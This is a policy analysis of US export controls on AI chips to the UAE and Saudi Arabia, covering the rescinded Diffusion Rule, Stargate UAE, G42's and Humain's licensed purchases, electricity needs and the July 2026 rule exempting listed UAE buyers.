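Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, while President Trump was visiting the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told his officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Kessler promised a replacement, but *Sovereign by necessity?* found in August 2026 that none had followed. It also describes a later letter that controlled AI models, as the rule would have, by requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

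The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS formally repealed it in a rule on remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In that rule, BIS states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

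The rule's effects can therefore only be estimated, apart from what companies did in anticipation. Anthropic said in April 2025 that Chinese firms were stockpiling chips ahead of the deadline. Plans from the time allow a rough estimate for the Gulf. CSIS put the near-term pipeline of G42 and its data centre company Khazna at 406 megawatts, enough for about 290,000 H100s if AI chips used all of it. With approval as a national operator, G42 could have filled those data centres by 2027 and stayed within its limit. Its longer-term pipeline of 5 gigawatts across the Middle East would have required a change to the rule or a move to a different tier.

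## The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus. The campus was the main project of the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a new agreement between their governments. The Commerce Department called it the largest AI campus outside the United States. More than eighteen months later, contractors have enclosed two buildings with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned total.

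### The framework of May 2025

The two governments announced commitments for the campus but published no chip numbers. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and several American companies would help operate it. The computing power would be "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", which could include G42's own cloud arm, Core42, if Washington approved it. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion. The two governments would also work on know-your-customer rules, which require cloud companies to check who is renting their chips.

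According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE also committed to bringing its national security regulations closer to American ones. In addition, it would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

The figure of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies, comes from unnamed people who described a draft to reporters. According to the Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025), the imports would run from 2025 until at least 2027 and perhaps 2030. The negotiators had left both the security requirements and the definition of an advanced chip to a working group that did not yet exist. The definition matters because half a million of the best chips of 2030 would have far more computing power than half a million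 B200s.

*U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) put G42's share at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it. Buying 100,000 B200s a year for three years would equal only about 690,000 H100s, so the article's sources must have assumed faster chips or more years. All of these quantities had only been leaked. Within days, however, *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called the 500,000 a guaranteed import quota.

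Reports also differ on what the UAE must build in America. The White House compares the facilities in the two countries by size and power. Reuters' sources said that G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for each one in the UAE. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) described dollar-for-dollar matching, with the UAE spending $8 billion to $10 billion in each country. Matching dollars could require much less than matching facilities. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will cost about $30 billion, so if the UAE pays $10 billion of that and matches only its own spending, it will have financed about a third of a comparable American site.

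In June 2026 the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) reported that the country was well ahead of its first-year investment targets. But those targets are part of a $1.4 trillion pledge that also covers energy, aviation and an aluminium smelter, and the embassy gave no separate figure for data centres.

### The campus and the cluster inside it

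Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster within the planned 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, though press reports often treat the two as the same thing. The campus plan covers 26 square kilometres and has room for many tenants. Stargate UAE is the first part under construction, and its own first phase is 200 megawatts. It takes its name from Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that builds AI data centres in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and the network equipment maker Cisco as its partners in Abu Dhabi.

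The other 4 gigawatts are much less certain. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Since the Iranian attacks of 2026, Emirati officials have been considering spreading the later data centres around the country, though G42 says work is going as planned, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

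The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025) quotes an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million B200s, more than any other AI project announced by May 2025. That is 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the equipment. At 500,000 chips a year, the UAE would need five years to fill the campus. Stargate UAE alone would take 500,000 chips, or five years of G42's reported share. To fill the cluster before 2030, some chips would have to come from the American companies' share, or the draft limits would have to be loosened. Those limits probably no longer apply, because the main buyers have not needed licences since July 2026.

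### Who owns, operates and uses the chips

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, promised that American companies would operate the data centres. That is partly true of Stargate UAE. G42 is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Khazna, G42's data centre company, is constructing the buildings. Its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, told Khaleej Times that Khazna's own team of more than 230 specialists runs its data centres and that this was not a job for anyone else (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). If the same arrangement holds at Stargate UAE, American companies will control the computers, while an Emirati company controls physical access, cooling and power.

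Ownership of the chips is less clear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and company disclosures, describes them in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* as "likely owned by G42 and used by OpenAI", though it says Oracle may be buying some of them. The partners have not published the lease, so outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI has the chips for, whether it has all of them, or what happens if one side wants to leave.

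The lease affects who gains in the AI race. Under the reported split, G42 receives 20% of the chips and American companies receive 80%. If G42 rents its share to OpenAI, American companies could be using nearly all the chips. Patel and colleagues expected hyperscalers to use G42's chips as well as their own. But G42 could also decline to renew the lease, and it would then have a frontier-sized cluster for its own models or for other customers, as far as Washington allowed.

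The partners also have not explained how much of the cluster will train models and how much will serve users. OpenAI describes Stargate in general as frontier-scale computing power. But Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished Abu Dhabi cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, Reuters reported. A gigawatt seems too much for that alone in a country of about 11 million people. OpenAI also wants to serve users within 2,000 miles, and it could use any remaining capacity for research or training.

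### The months without licences, and the first approvals

After the unveiling, American companies and G42 still needed a licence from BIS for each large chip order. The Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times describes the licensing process as slow and often late. The governments spent the summer negotiating, partly over the risk from China. In mid-October, when the foundations of Stargate UAE were already under construction, Semafor still described the American export rules as undefined.

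BIS approved the American companies first. Microsoft received a licence in September 2025 for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, and BIS also cleared Oracle to use advanced chips in the UAE. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that these approvals did not extend to G42 or any other Emirati company. Approving American companies first was consistent with Lutnick's assurance that Washington would authorise data centres only with operators it had approved.

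On 19 November, during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced licences for G42 and for Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. By TPP, that is about 133,000 H100s for each company. TPP overstates the GB300's advantage in training, however, because it counts the chip's speed with 4-bit numbers, while training usually uses 16-bit precision. At 16-bit precision, 35,000 GB300s match about 88,000 H100s, which could complete a training run a thousand times the size of GPT-3's in about three and a half months. The licence therefore allowed G42 to build a large cluster, but covered only a third of its reported share of chips for one year.

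The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank that favours the exports, called the sale modest compared with the 500,000 or so chips that a gigawatt requires. At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would need 70 megawatts, about a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. By the end of 2025, the licences to Microsoft and G42 covered a total of some 40,000 to 43,000 GB300s. Oracle's would add to that total, but there is no public figure for them. Unless Oracle's orders were very large, BIS had licensed only a small part of the half million chips that the draft set aside for that year.

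The licences depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor. The department did not publish them, and people who spoke to Hawkins about the deal would not describe them. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute supported the sales but urged the department to publish the requirements so that other companies would know what standard to meet. Publication would also help sceptics, because the public cannot currently tell whether G42 must accept unannounced inspections, or whether Chinese companies may rent its chips to run finished models.

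G42 says it is testing a safeguard of its own, the Common Operating Picture, which would use cryptography to track every job on its clusters and let American officials see in real time who is using the chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, who welcomed the system and called it voluntary. If it works as described, it goes further than most cloud companies would. However, its records of who is using the chips will be reliable only if the people who open accounts are properly checked. Patel and colleagues give the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which made most of the processors for Huawei's Ascend AI chips because it took the orders from another company, Sophgo.

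### How far the first 200 megawatts have got

OpenAI promised in May 2025 that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be live in 2026. Reuters' Stephen Nellis reported that this first phase would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips. In December 2025, Kamel (2025) reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that the phase was due in that quarter and that workers had already poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete.

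In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch of advanced chips had reached the country and that more were on the way, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He did not say how many had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the batch contained two thousand chips or thirty thousand. The article does not identify the buyer or the building.

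By August, Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings, placed equipment on their roofs and begun installation inside. Jasmin told Khaleej Times that the war had not delayed deliveries, because Khazna had bought hundreds of pieces of equipment early and stored them on site. He expected to hand the capacity over to customers before the end of the year. The first phase had not opened by the end of the third quarter. In October, *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, a report on Gulf data centres in the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano, described it as almost finished. G42 was still promising to open it in 2026 but had not given an exact date.

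On 23 November Epoch AI still listed Stargate UAE as under construction. As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed that any of its chips are running. A handover in December would keep Khazna's promise, but OpenAI would still have to test the machines before relying on them, so useful work might not begin until 2027.

The Emirati government has at times given a higher figure than the 200 megawatts that G42 and OpenAI use. Its embassy in Washington says the campus will bring 500 megawatts online in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Jasmin's account. In August Khazna had almost 370 megawatts under construction or in final testing in the whole country, and he expected it to go live in another 12 to 14 months. Either another builder is working on the campus or the embassy is counting something other than finished data centres.

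Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will reach its full gigawatt in the first quarter of 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. It would then have computing power equal to about 2 million H100s, nearly three times what a gigawatt of actual H100s would provide, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The projection assumes that the UAE can buy several hundred thousand of these newer chips in about two years.

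### Electricity for the campus

The campus could be hard to supply with electricity, even in a country with cheap energy. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts the UAE's electricity use in 2025 at about 173 terawatt-hours, of which data centres used about 3. Running day and night, a 5-gigawatt campus would use 43.8 terawatt-hours a year, about a quarter of the country's 2025 total and nearly 15 times what its data centres used.

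| Planned stage | Capacity | AI chips, at 2 kW each | Electricity a year at full load | Share of UAE use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 100,000 | 1.8 TWh | 1% |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 500,000 | 8.8 TWh | 5% |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 2.5 million | 43.8 TWh | 25% |

These figures are rough. Data centres seldom draw their full load all year, which would lower the figures. But if the planned capacity covers only the computers, as Epoch AI assumes for Stargate UAE, cooling will add to the total, most of all in summer, when air conditioning already pushes Emirati electricity demand to its peak.

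The existing power system could probably supply the first 200 megawatts, and perhaps the first gigawatt, but the full campus would need new power plants. The developers intend to use nuclear, solar and gas power. The UAE's only nuclear plant, Barakah, has four reactors with a combined capacity of 5.6 gigawatts, so the campus could consume nearly all its output, which other customers already use. Solar panels in the desert produce on average about a quarter of their rated power, so supplying 5 gigawatts from solar alone would take about 20 gigawatts of panels and enough batteries to last the night. Gas plants are simpler to build and can run at any hour, but they burn fuel Abu Dhabi could otherwise sell. Jasmin acknowledged that the campus depends on generation and transmission lines outside Khazna's control.

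The plan is still possible. Abu Dhabi has the money, and its government can approve a power plant much faster than most American states can. But the UAE does not have 5 gigawatts of spare generating capacity, although accounts of its energy wealth sometimes suggest it does, so the later stages will have to wait for generators as well as chips.

### The case for hosting American developers

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who negotiated with Sheikh Tahnoon, argued that in the competition between the US and China, the country that gained partners fastest would win. His colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the Gulf deals would help "lock in the American tech stack", meaning the chips, cloud services and models that customers build on and find hard to replace. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that only two countries could build AI infrastructure at scale and that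 he wanted as many others as possible to use America's.

This view has support in both parties. Amos Hochstein, an energy envoy under President Biden, said he would rather work with the UAE than with Spain, which had put Huawei equipment in its intelligence systems. Brett McGurk, who coordinated Middle East policy in Biden's White House, doubted that America could win the AI race without partners that have capital and energy. He now advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE.

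The argument is persuasive for the UAE itself, where OpenAI and Microsoft already have government customers, but weaker for the wider region. The Commerce Department pointed out that nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 kilometres of the campus, so services from there would respond quickly. A signal in optical fibre takes about 32 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, compared with roughly 110 for the round trip between the Gulf and Virginia. The difference is noticeable in a spoken conversation but hardly in a written answer that takes several seconds. Users in Karachi or Nairobi can already use ChatGPT through data centres elsewhere. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that G42's announcement named no overseas customers.

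The second argument, made by Patel and colleagues, is that the deals would give American companies more computing power at a time when American electricity grids were reaching their limits and Europe had been too slow with power and permits. The Gulf funds can also borrow and invest more cheaply than most of their American counterparts, and will back projects that a hyperscaler's finance chief would consider speculative. Soliman called the rivalry with China a "compute marathon", in which the United States has to add capacity abroad as well as at home.

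This is the better of the two arguments if American developers are short of electricity rather than chips. The UAE's matching investments add money and buildings in the United States but no chips, so they would not solve a chip shortage. The gain in capacity also depends on Abu Dhabi being quicker, and so far no computing power has been confirmed as supplied to OpenAI from the campus.

### The objections, and what the administration answered

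Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned hours before the unveiling that the deal could undermine efforts to build AI's future in America. In a letter a few days later, he and seven other Democratic senators asked for guardrails to protect human rights and keep the technology from reaching Russia or China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, also wanted "verifiable guardrails" before any agreement went forward. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever separate completely from China.

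The administration answered the question about diversion most fully. Sacks said that AI servers can't be smuggled in a briefcase like diamonds, and that an inspector could visit the data centre and count the racks. He is largely right about the hardware in a cluster this size. Patel and colleagues agreed that large-scale diversion was unlikely, since American companies would operate or rent most of the machines. They preferred inspections to software that reports a chip's location, because anyone with physical access could falsify the location.

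Counting racks does not protect the models that run on them, because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing any servers. Patel and colleagues pointed out that the weights of an advanced model represent billions of dollars of work but fit into a few terabytes. They recommended protection against hackers, secure hardware that limits how fast data can leave, guards and cameras, and background checks on staff. Khazna would be partly responsible for the last two if its employees run the buildings.

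Schumer's first objection, that the capacity belongs in America, raises a harder problem. The UAE's monarchy would supply the land and electricity for one of OpenAI's largest clusters, and would probably own the chips too. It could benefit from this position without stealing anything. In a dispute with Washington or over the rent, it could delay an expansion or hint at trouble with the power supply. Lutnick replied that data centres in the UAE could operate only with approved companies such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI. That restriction keeps out other companies but does not reduce the monarchy's influence over the approved ones.

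Washington has some leverage in return. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, and G42 will need American permission, or at least American goodwill, for each new generation. If the UAE cut off access to the campus, it would also lose the reputation for reliability on which its whole plan depends. The balance of leverage will depend on how much of OpenAI's work moves to Abu Dhabi. OpenAI could get through a dispute by slowing some research if a tenth of its computing power were there. If the share were a third, the company would have to take the UAE's wishes seriously, as would any American president who cared about OpenAI's lead.

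Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made a narrower criticism in July 2026. The UAE had fought alongside the United States against Iran, but Sobolik told the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner in a war did not show it could keep a data centre secure. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision to loosen the controls that month as one of the administration's most significant achievements. Sobolik's doubt will be easier to test once the two buildings in Abu Dhabi are full of chips and OpenAI has decided which models to run there.

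## Humain and Saudi Arabia's licensed purchases

Saudi Arabia began buying at the same time as the UAE, but it put nearly all of its national effort into one company, Humain. Humain has announced plans for as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips. In October 2026 it gave dates for about 27,000 of them, but the contracts for 21,000 of those were not yet final.

### From 18,000 chips to 600,000, and back to 27,000

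On 13 May 2025, a day after Humain launched, NVIDIA (2025) announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand chips. The first phase would be a single supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s, which would need about 36 megawatts at 2 kilowatts per chip. None of these chips had an export licence yet.

Six months later, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, HUMAIN (2025) raised the total to as many as 600,000 chips in three years. An unspecified number would go to data centres in the United States that Humain planned to develop with the American company Global AI. Chips installed there need no export licence and do not add to computing power in Saudi Arabia. Semafor later reported that Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years. That figure may have covered only the Saudi part, or it may have been a different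 forecast. Six hundred thousand chips would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to official figures quoted in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026).

BIS's licence that November allowed the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about 6% of the 600,000. At the end of 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wrote on LinkedIn that the first shipment of Nvidia's latest chips had arrived and that his team would try to have everything running by the new year. He did not say how many chips had arrived in the post, which the business magazine Amwal carried. By September 2026 Humain had opened a cloud service on Nvidia B300s, which are closely related to the GB300, and Saudi ministries and companies were already using it, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*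 (2026).

The October 2026 plan is the most detailed so far. Humain would start installing 14 megawatts of B300s, about 6,000 chips, before the end of the year, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. From mid-2027, it would add 70 megawatts of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, about 21,000 in all. Of those 70 megawatts, 50 are for an American client that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The Vera Rubin part still depends on final agreements.

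| Date | Quantity | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 18,000 GB300s | Announced |
| November 2025 | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the US | Announced |
| November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed |
| End of 2025 | First Nvidia shipment, size not published | Delivered |
| September 2026 | B300s in Humain's cloud, number not published | Running |
| October 2026 | About 6,000 B300s, starting by the end of 2026 | Announced, with a near date |
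| October 2026 | About 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, from mid-2027 | Announced, contracts not final |

The 6,000 B300s are 1% of the 600,000 chips. In 16-bit training, they would match roughly 14,000 H100s and take nearly two years to complete a training run with a thousand times the compute of GPT-3's. The October plan includes no GB300s, so it is unclear from the plan what became of the 18,000-chip supercomputer.

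The Vera Rubin chips may need another licence. Based on the speeds Nvidia has announced, each has about 2.3 times the TPP of a GB300, so 21,000 of them would count as nearly 50,000 GB300s if BIS measures equivalence by TPP. The American client's share alone would fill the 2025 licence, but Humain's own share would fit within it if earlier shipments have left enough of it unused.

### Buildings and money

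Humain's construction dates have slipped too. In 2025 Amin promised a data centre in Riyadh and another in Dammam, each with up to 100 megawatts by the second quarter of 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain begins building first AI data centers*. At the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh, which opened on 31 August 2026, he said Humain aimed to have 250 megawatts running by the end of the year and a gigawatt in 2027, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *رئيس «هيوماين»: السعودية تمتلك كل مقومات التوسع في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). By late October Humain had raised its 2027 target to 1.7 gigawatts.

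The contracts suggest a slower pace. One 250-megawatt project began issuing work orders only in October 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain’s buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew* (2026). A new site in Riyadh will start with 16.2 megawatts in about 16 months. Humain and the developer DataVolt have broken ground on 100 megawatts at Neom, the planned city on the Red Sea. They expect the first capacity there in the last quarter of 2027, though Neom's statement, carried by CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center*, gave 2028. Amin could still reach 250 megawatts this year if he counts buildings that have electricity but few chips.

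Money now limits Humain as well. The Saudi government is holding down spending, and Humain wants to depend less on its shareholders. The state oil company, Aramco, has bought 49% of Humain, leaving the Public Investment Fund with 51%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). A state infrastructure fund is providing the $667 million for chips, substations and grid connections. At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE, that would pay for about 18 megawatts of equipped data centre, and Humain's target of 3 gigawatts by 2030 would cost more than $110 billion.

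### Who would use the chips

Humain hopes to sign up customers first and then borrow against their contracts. Its main selling point is cheap electricity. The first phase of one Saudi solar farm produces power for just over a cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Mint's *Saudi Arabia wants to host the world’s cheapest data centres*. A chip drawing 2 kilowatts all year uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours, so paying one cent instead of eight, a fairly typical industrial price in the United States, saves about $1,200 a year. That is small next to the cost of the chip and its share of the building, which is around $76,000 at the Stargate UAE rate, or $15,000 a year over five years. Solar power also stops at night. For an American developer, getting a large site connected quickly is probably worth more than the lower electricity bill.

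Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models, was an early customer. Its chief executive, Amit Jain, later told Semafor that the licence had removed the biggest uncertainty and that Luma would start using Saudi computing power within weeks, mainly to serve users. Luma was not a fully independent customer, because Humain had led a $900 million investment in it. The two companies also announced Project Halo, a 2-gigawatt cluster, which Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* included among the visit's agreements. Investors had valued Luma at a little over $4 billion, and Halo would cost about $75 billion at Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt.

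Elon Musk's xAI matters more to the race because it trains frontier models. In November 2025 it agreed to develop a site of at least 500 megawatts with Humain. The site would help train future versions of xAI's Grok model and serve users. The first cluster would use the 18,000 GB300s announced in May, so adding the two announcements counts those chips twice. The site would start at 50 megawatts, according to *Elon Musk Announces xAI, Humain, Nvidia Partnership To Launch 500MW Project* (Gill, 2025). Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before xAI merged with Musk's SpaceX, according to *Humain CEO Tareq Amin Injects $3B Into Elon Musk’s xAI* (Observer, 2026).

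In October 2026 the xAI site was still only a commitment. In *SpaceX*, an article on a small investment site, Heffernan (2026) put the merged company's computing capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, all around Memphis, Tennessee. He described plans to reach 10 gigawatts there. If Musk can expand that fast in the United States, he has less need for computing capacity in Saudi Arabia.

Amazon's plan has become smaller, or at least more cautious. In *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025), Amazon promised up to 150,000 accelerators in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh, which its cloud business, AWS, would manage. Humain described them all as Nvidia GPUs the same day, but Amazon included its own Trainium chips in the total. In August 2026 Amazon described the zone as up to 50 megawatts by 2028. At 2 kilowatts each, that would power 25,000 chips, a sixth of the earlier maximum. Trainium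 chips generally draw less power, so the zone could hold more of them, and Amazon may add later phases. An AWS executive told the LEAP conference that the zone would open in the first half of 2027, according to Arab News' *LEAP opens with major AI projects*.

The unnamed American client's 50 megawatts match both Amazon's zone and xAI's first stage, so the size does not identify the client. Together AI, an American company that rents out computing power, has a separate agreement for 55 megawatts. Nebius, a Dutch competitor, signed a preliminary agreement in October for up to 50 megawatts at Neom, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Both companies would rent the capacity to others. American developers could end up using much of it, but Washington would have to rely on the companies' checks to identify the final customers.

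If Humain carries out the October plan in full, its American client will get 60% of the electrical capacity and Humain's cloud will get the rest. But the first 6,000 chips due are all for Humain's cloud, so at least until mid-2027, a Saudi state company will decide who uses most of the Nvidia chips it has ordered, within whatever conditions BIS has attached.

### Chips from other makers

Humain also buys from Nvidia's competitors. In May 2025, AMD agreed to supply up to 500 megawatts of computing capacity over five years, in a collaboration worth up to $10 billion. By August 2026, a cluster of AMD's MI355X chips was running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called it the company's largest cluster outside the United States for inference, or serving finished models. The cluster's size is not public. The next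 phase is up to 250 megawatts over two to three years, starting with 25 megawatts. A joint venture with AMD and Cisco is meant to reach a gigawatt by 2030.

Qualcomm supplies inference chips, which the software company Adobe uses to run a service that writes captions for data. Groq, an American chip company unrelated to xAI's Grok, had agreed to supply $1.5 billion of chips to Aramco's technology arm before Humain existed. Groq's chips are also for inference, so they are cheap for answering users but unattractive to developers who want to switch their chips between serving and training.

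These purchases make Humain less dependent on Nvidia but no less dependent on the US government, since AMD's and Qualcomm's advanced chips need the same American approvals. The Commerce Department defined Humain's 2025 limit in terms of equivalent Nvidia chips, and it is not publicly known whether AMD's chips count towards that limit or have their own licences.

### The agreement with Washington

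The two governments signed an AI memorandum during the November 2025 visit. The White House said it gives the kingdom access to American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. The Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, and the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, also signed a Strategic AI Partnership that includes the supply of advanced semiconductors, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US say Strategic AI Partnership includes advanced semiconductor supply* (2025). Both agreements were part of a larger package that built on $600 billion of Saudi investment pledges, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) credits to President Trump's visit in May.

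Neither document is an export licence, so Humain still needs BIS's permission for its chips. BIS can also revoke a licence, which would stop later shipments but would not recover chips already installed.

### Why the UAE has a status and Saudi Arabia only licences

G42 and Humain received identical approvals in November 2025, but only Humain has needed a licence since the UAE moved to Group A:5 in July 2026. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that the Saudi arrangement "may be ephemeral", because Washington can withdraw a licence for a particular product or user.

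Defence ties are the most convincing of these. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, a status it shares only with India. BIS cited the defence partnership when it moved India to A:5 in 2018. Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally, a more common status that Japan and Pakistan also hold. The war probably widened the gap, since the UAE's promotion followed its airstrikes on Iran.

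Compliance may also have mattered. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling, as the July rule mentions. Park did not know whether Humain had a similar arrangement. Having an officer in the country makes it easier to check where chips are, but the US had one there during the years it was delaying G42's orders, so the officer's presence can't be the whole explanation.

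The UAE may also have started earlier. It agreed its framework with Washington in May 2025, and the rule appeared 14 months later. Fourteen months from the Saudi memorandum is January 2027. Park told readers to treat this explanation with caution. The best evidence for it would be a Saudi promotion in early 2027.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both have ties to China, so those ties do not clearly distinguish them. Some American security experts worried about Saudi Arabia's defence technology agreements with China and about Aramco's enthusiasm for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025). Huawei also runs a cloud service in the kingdom. But the UAE has a history with Huawei too, and its state funds still invest in China. Running DeepSeek's published models on Aramco's computers does not give DeepSeek any chips, but it does show that buyers can use American hardware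 without using American models. Aramco now owns nearly half of the company that holds the chip licence.

Humain appears to be preparing for better terms. It plans to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and is looking for outside investors. Mohammed Soliman, who studies AI infrastructure at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that these steps would pay for construction and prepare Humain for terms like G42's. Washington would gain much more say over Humain's customers if American shareholders took a large stake than if Humain made only a small public listing.

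### Qatar and the smaller Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the UAE were essentially the only Gulf states with access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in November 2025. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* describes them as the only countries with access outside America's closest partners, but Malaysia and others could then buy such chips without a licence. Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman remained under the licence requirement of October 2023. Major Non-NATO Ally status has not exempted Qatar, Kuwait or Bahrain from it.

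Qatar is the most likely of the four to become a large buyer. It has gas for power stations and a rich sovereign fund. The fund set up an AI company, Qai, in December 2025 and announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build data centres. So far, Qatar has been involved at the frontier more as an investor, through the fund's stake in Anthropic, than as a place where developers run their chips. Bahrain already hosts AWS data centres, whose customers use computing power that Amazon controls.

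## The July 2026 rule that gave the UAE licence-free chips

On 10 July 2026 BIS allowed a short list of buyers in the UAE to import advanced AI chips without a licence and in any quantity. Until then, G42 and the American companies building in Abu Dhabi needed US government approval for their orders, as Humain still does in Saudi Arabia. BIS issued the rule without publishing a draft or inviting comments, as export control law allows, and it took effect the same day.

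### How the rule treats chips

The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations*, moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:4 (the missile list) and D:3 (the chemical and biological weapons list) and into A:5, the group of close partners. The October 2023 licence requirement for AI chips exempts countries in A:5, so this move alone would have let nearly every buyer in the UAE get them without a licence. But BIS applied the requirement to the UAE by name, then exempted the buyers on a new list. A Dubai company that is not on the list still needs a licence for a B200, unlike a German company in Munich.

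The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. An unlisted dealer can therefore buy chips for Microsoft but can't keep them. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, advise exporters to check all of these parties, not just the purchaser. The rule does not specify whether a customer who rents time on the chips counts as an end user. BIS treated rental as outside its rules in earlier guidance, so G42 can probably rent its chips to unlisted companies.

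| Approved entities | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under the STA exemption | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (with G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

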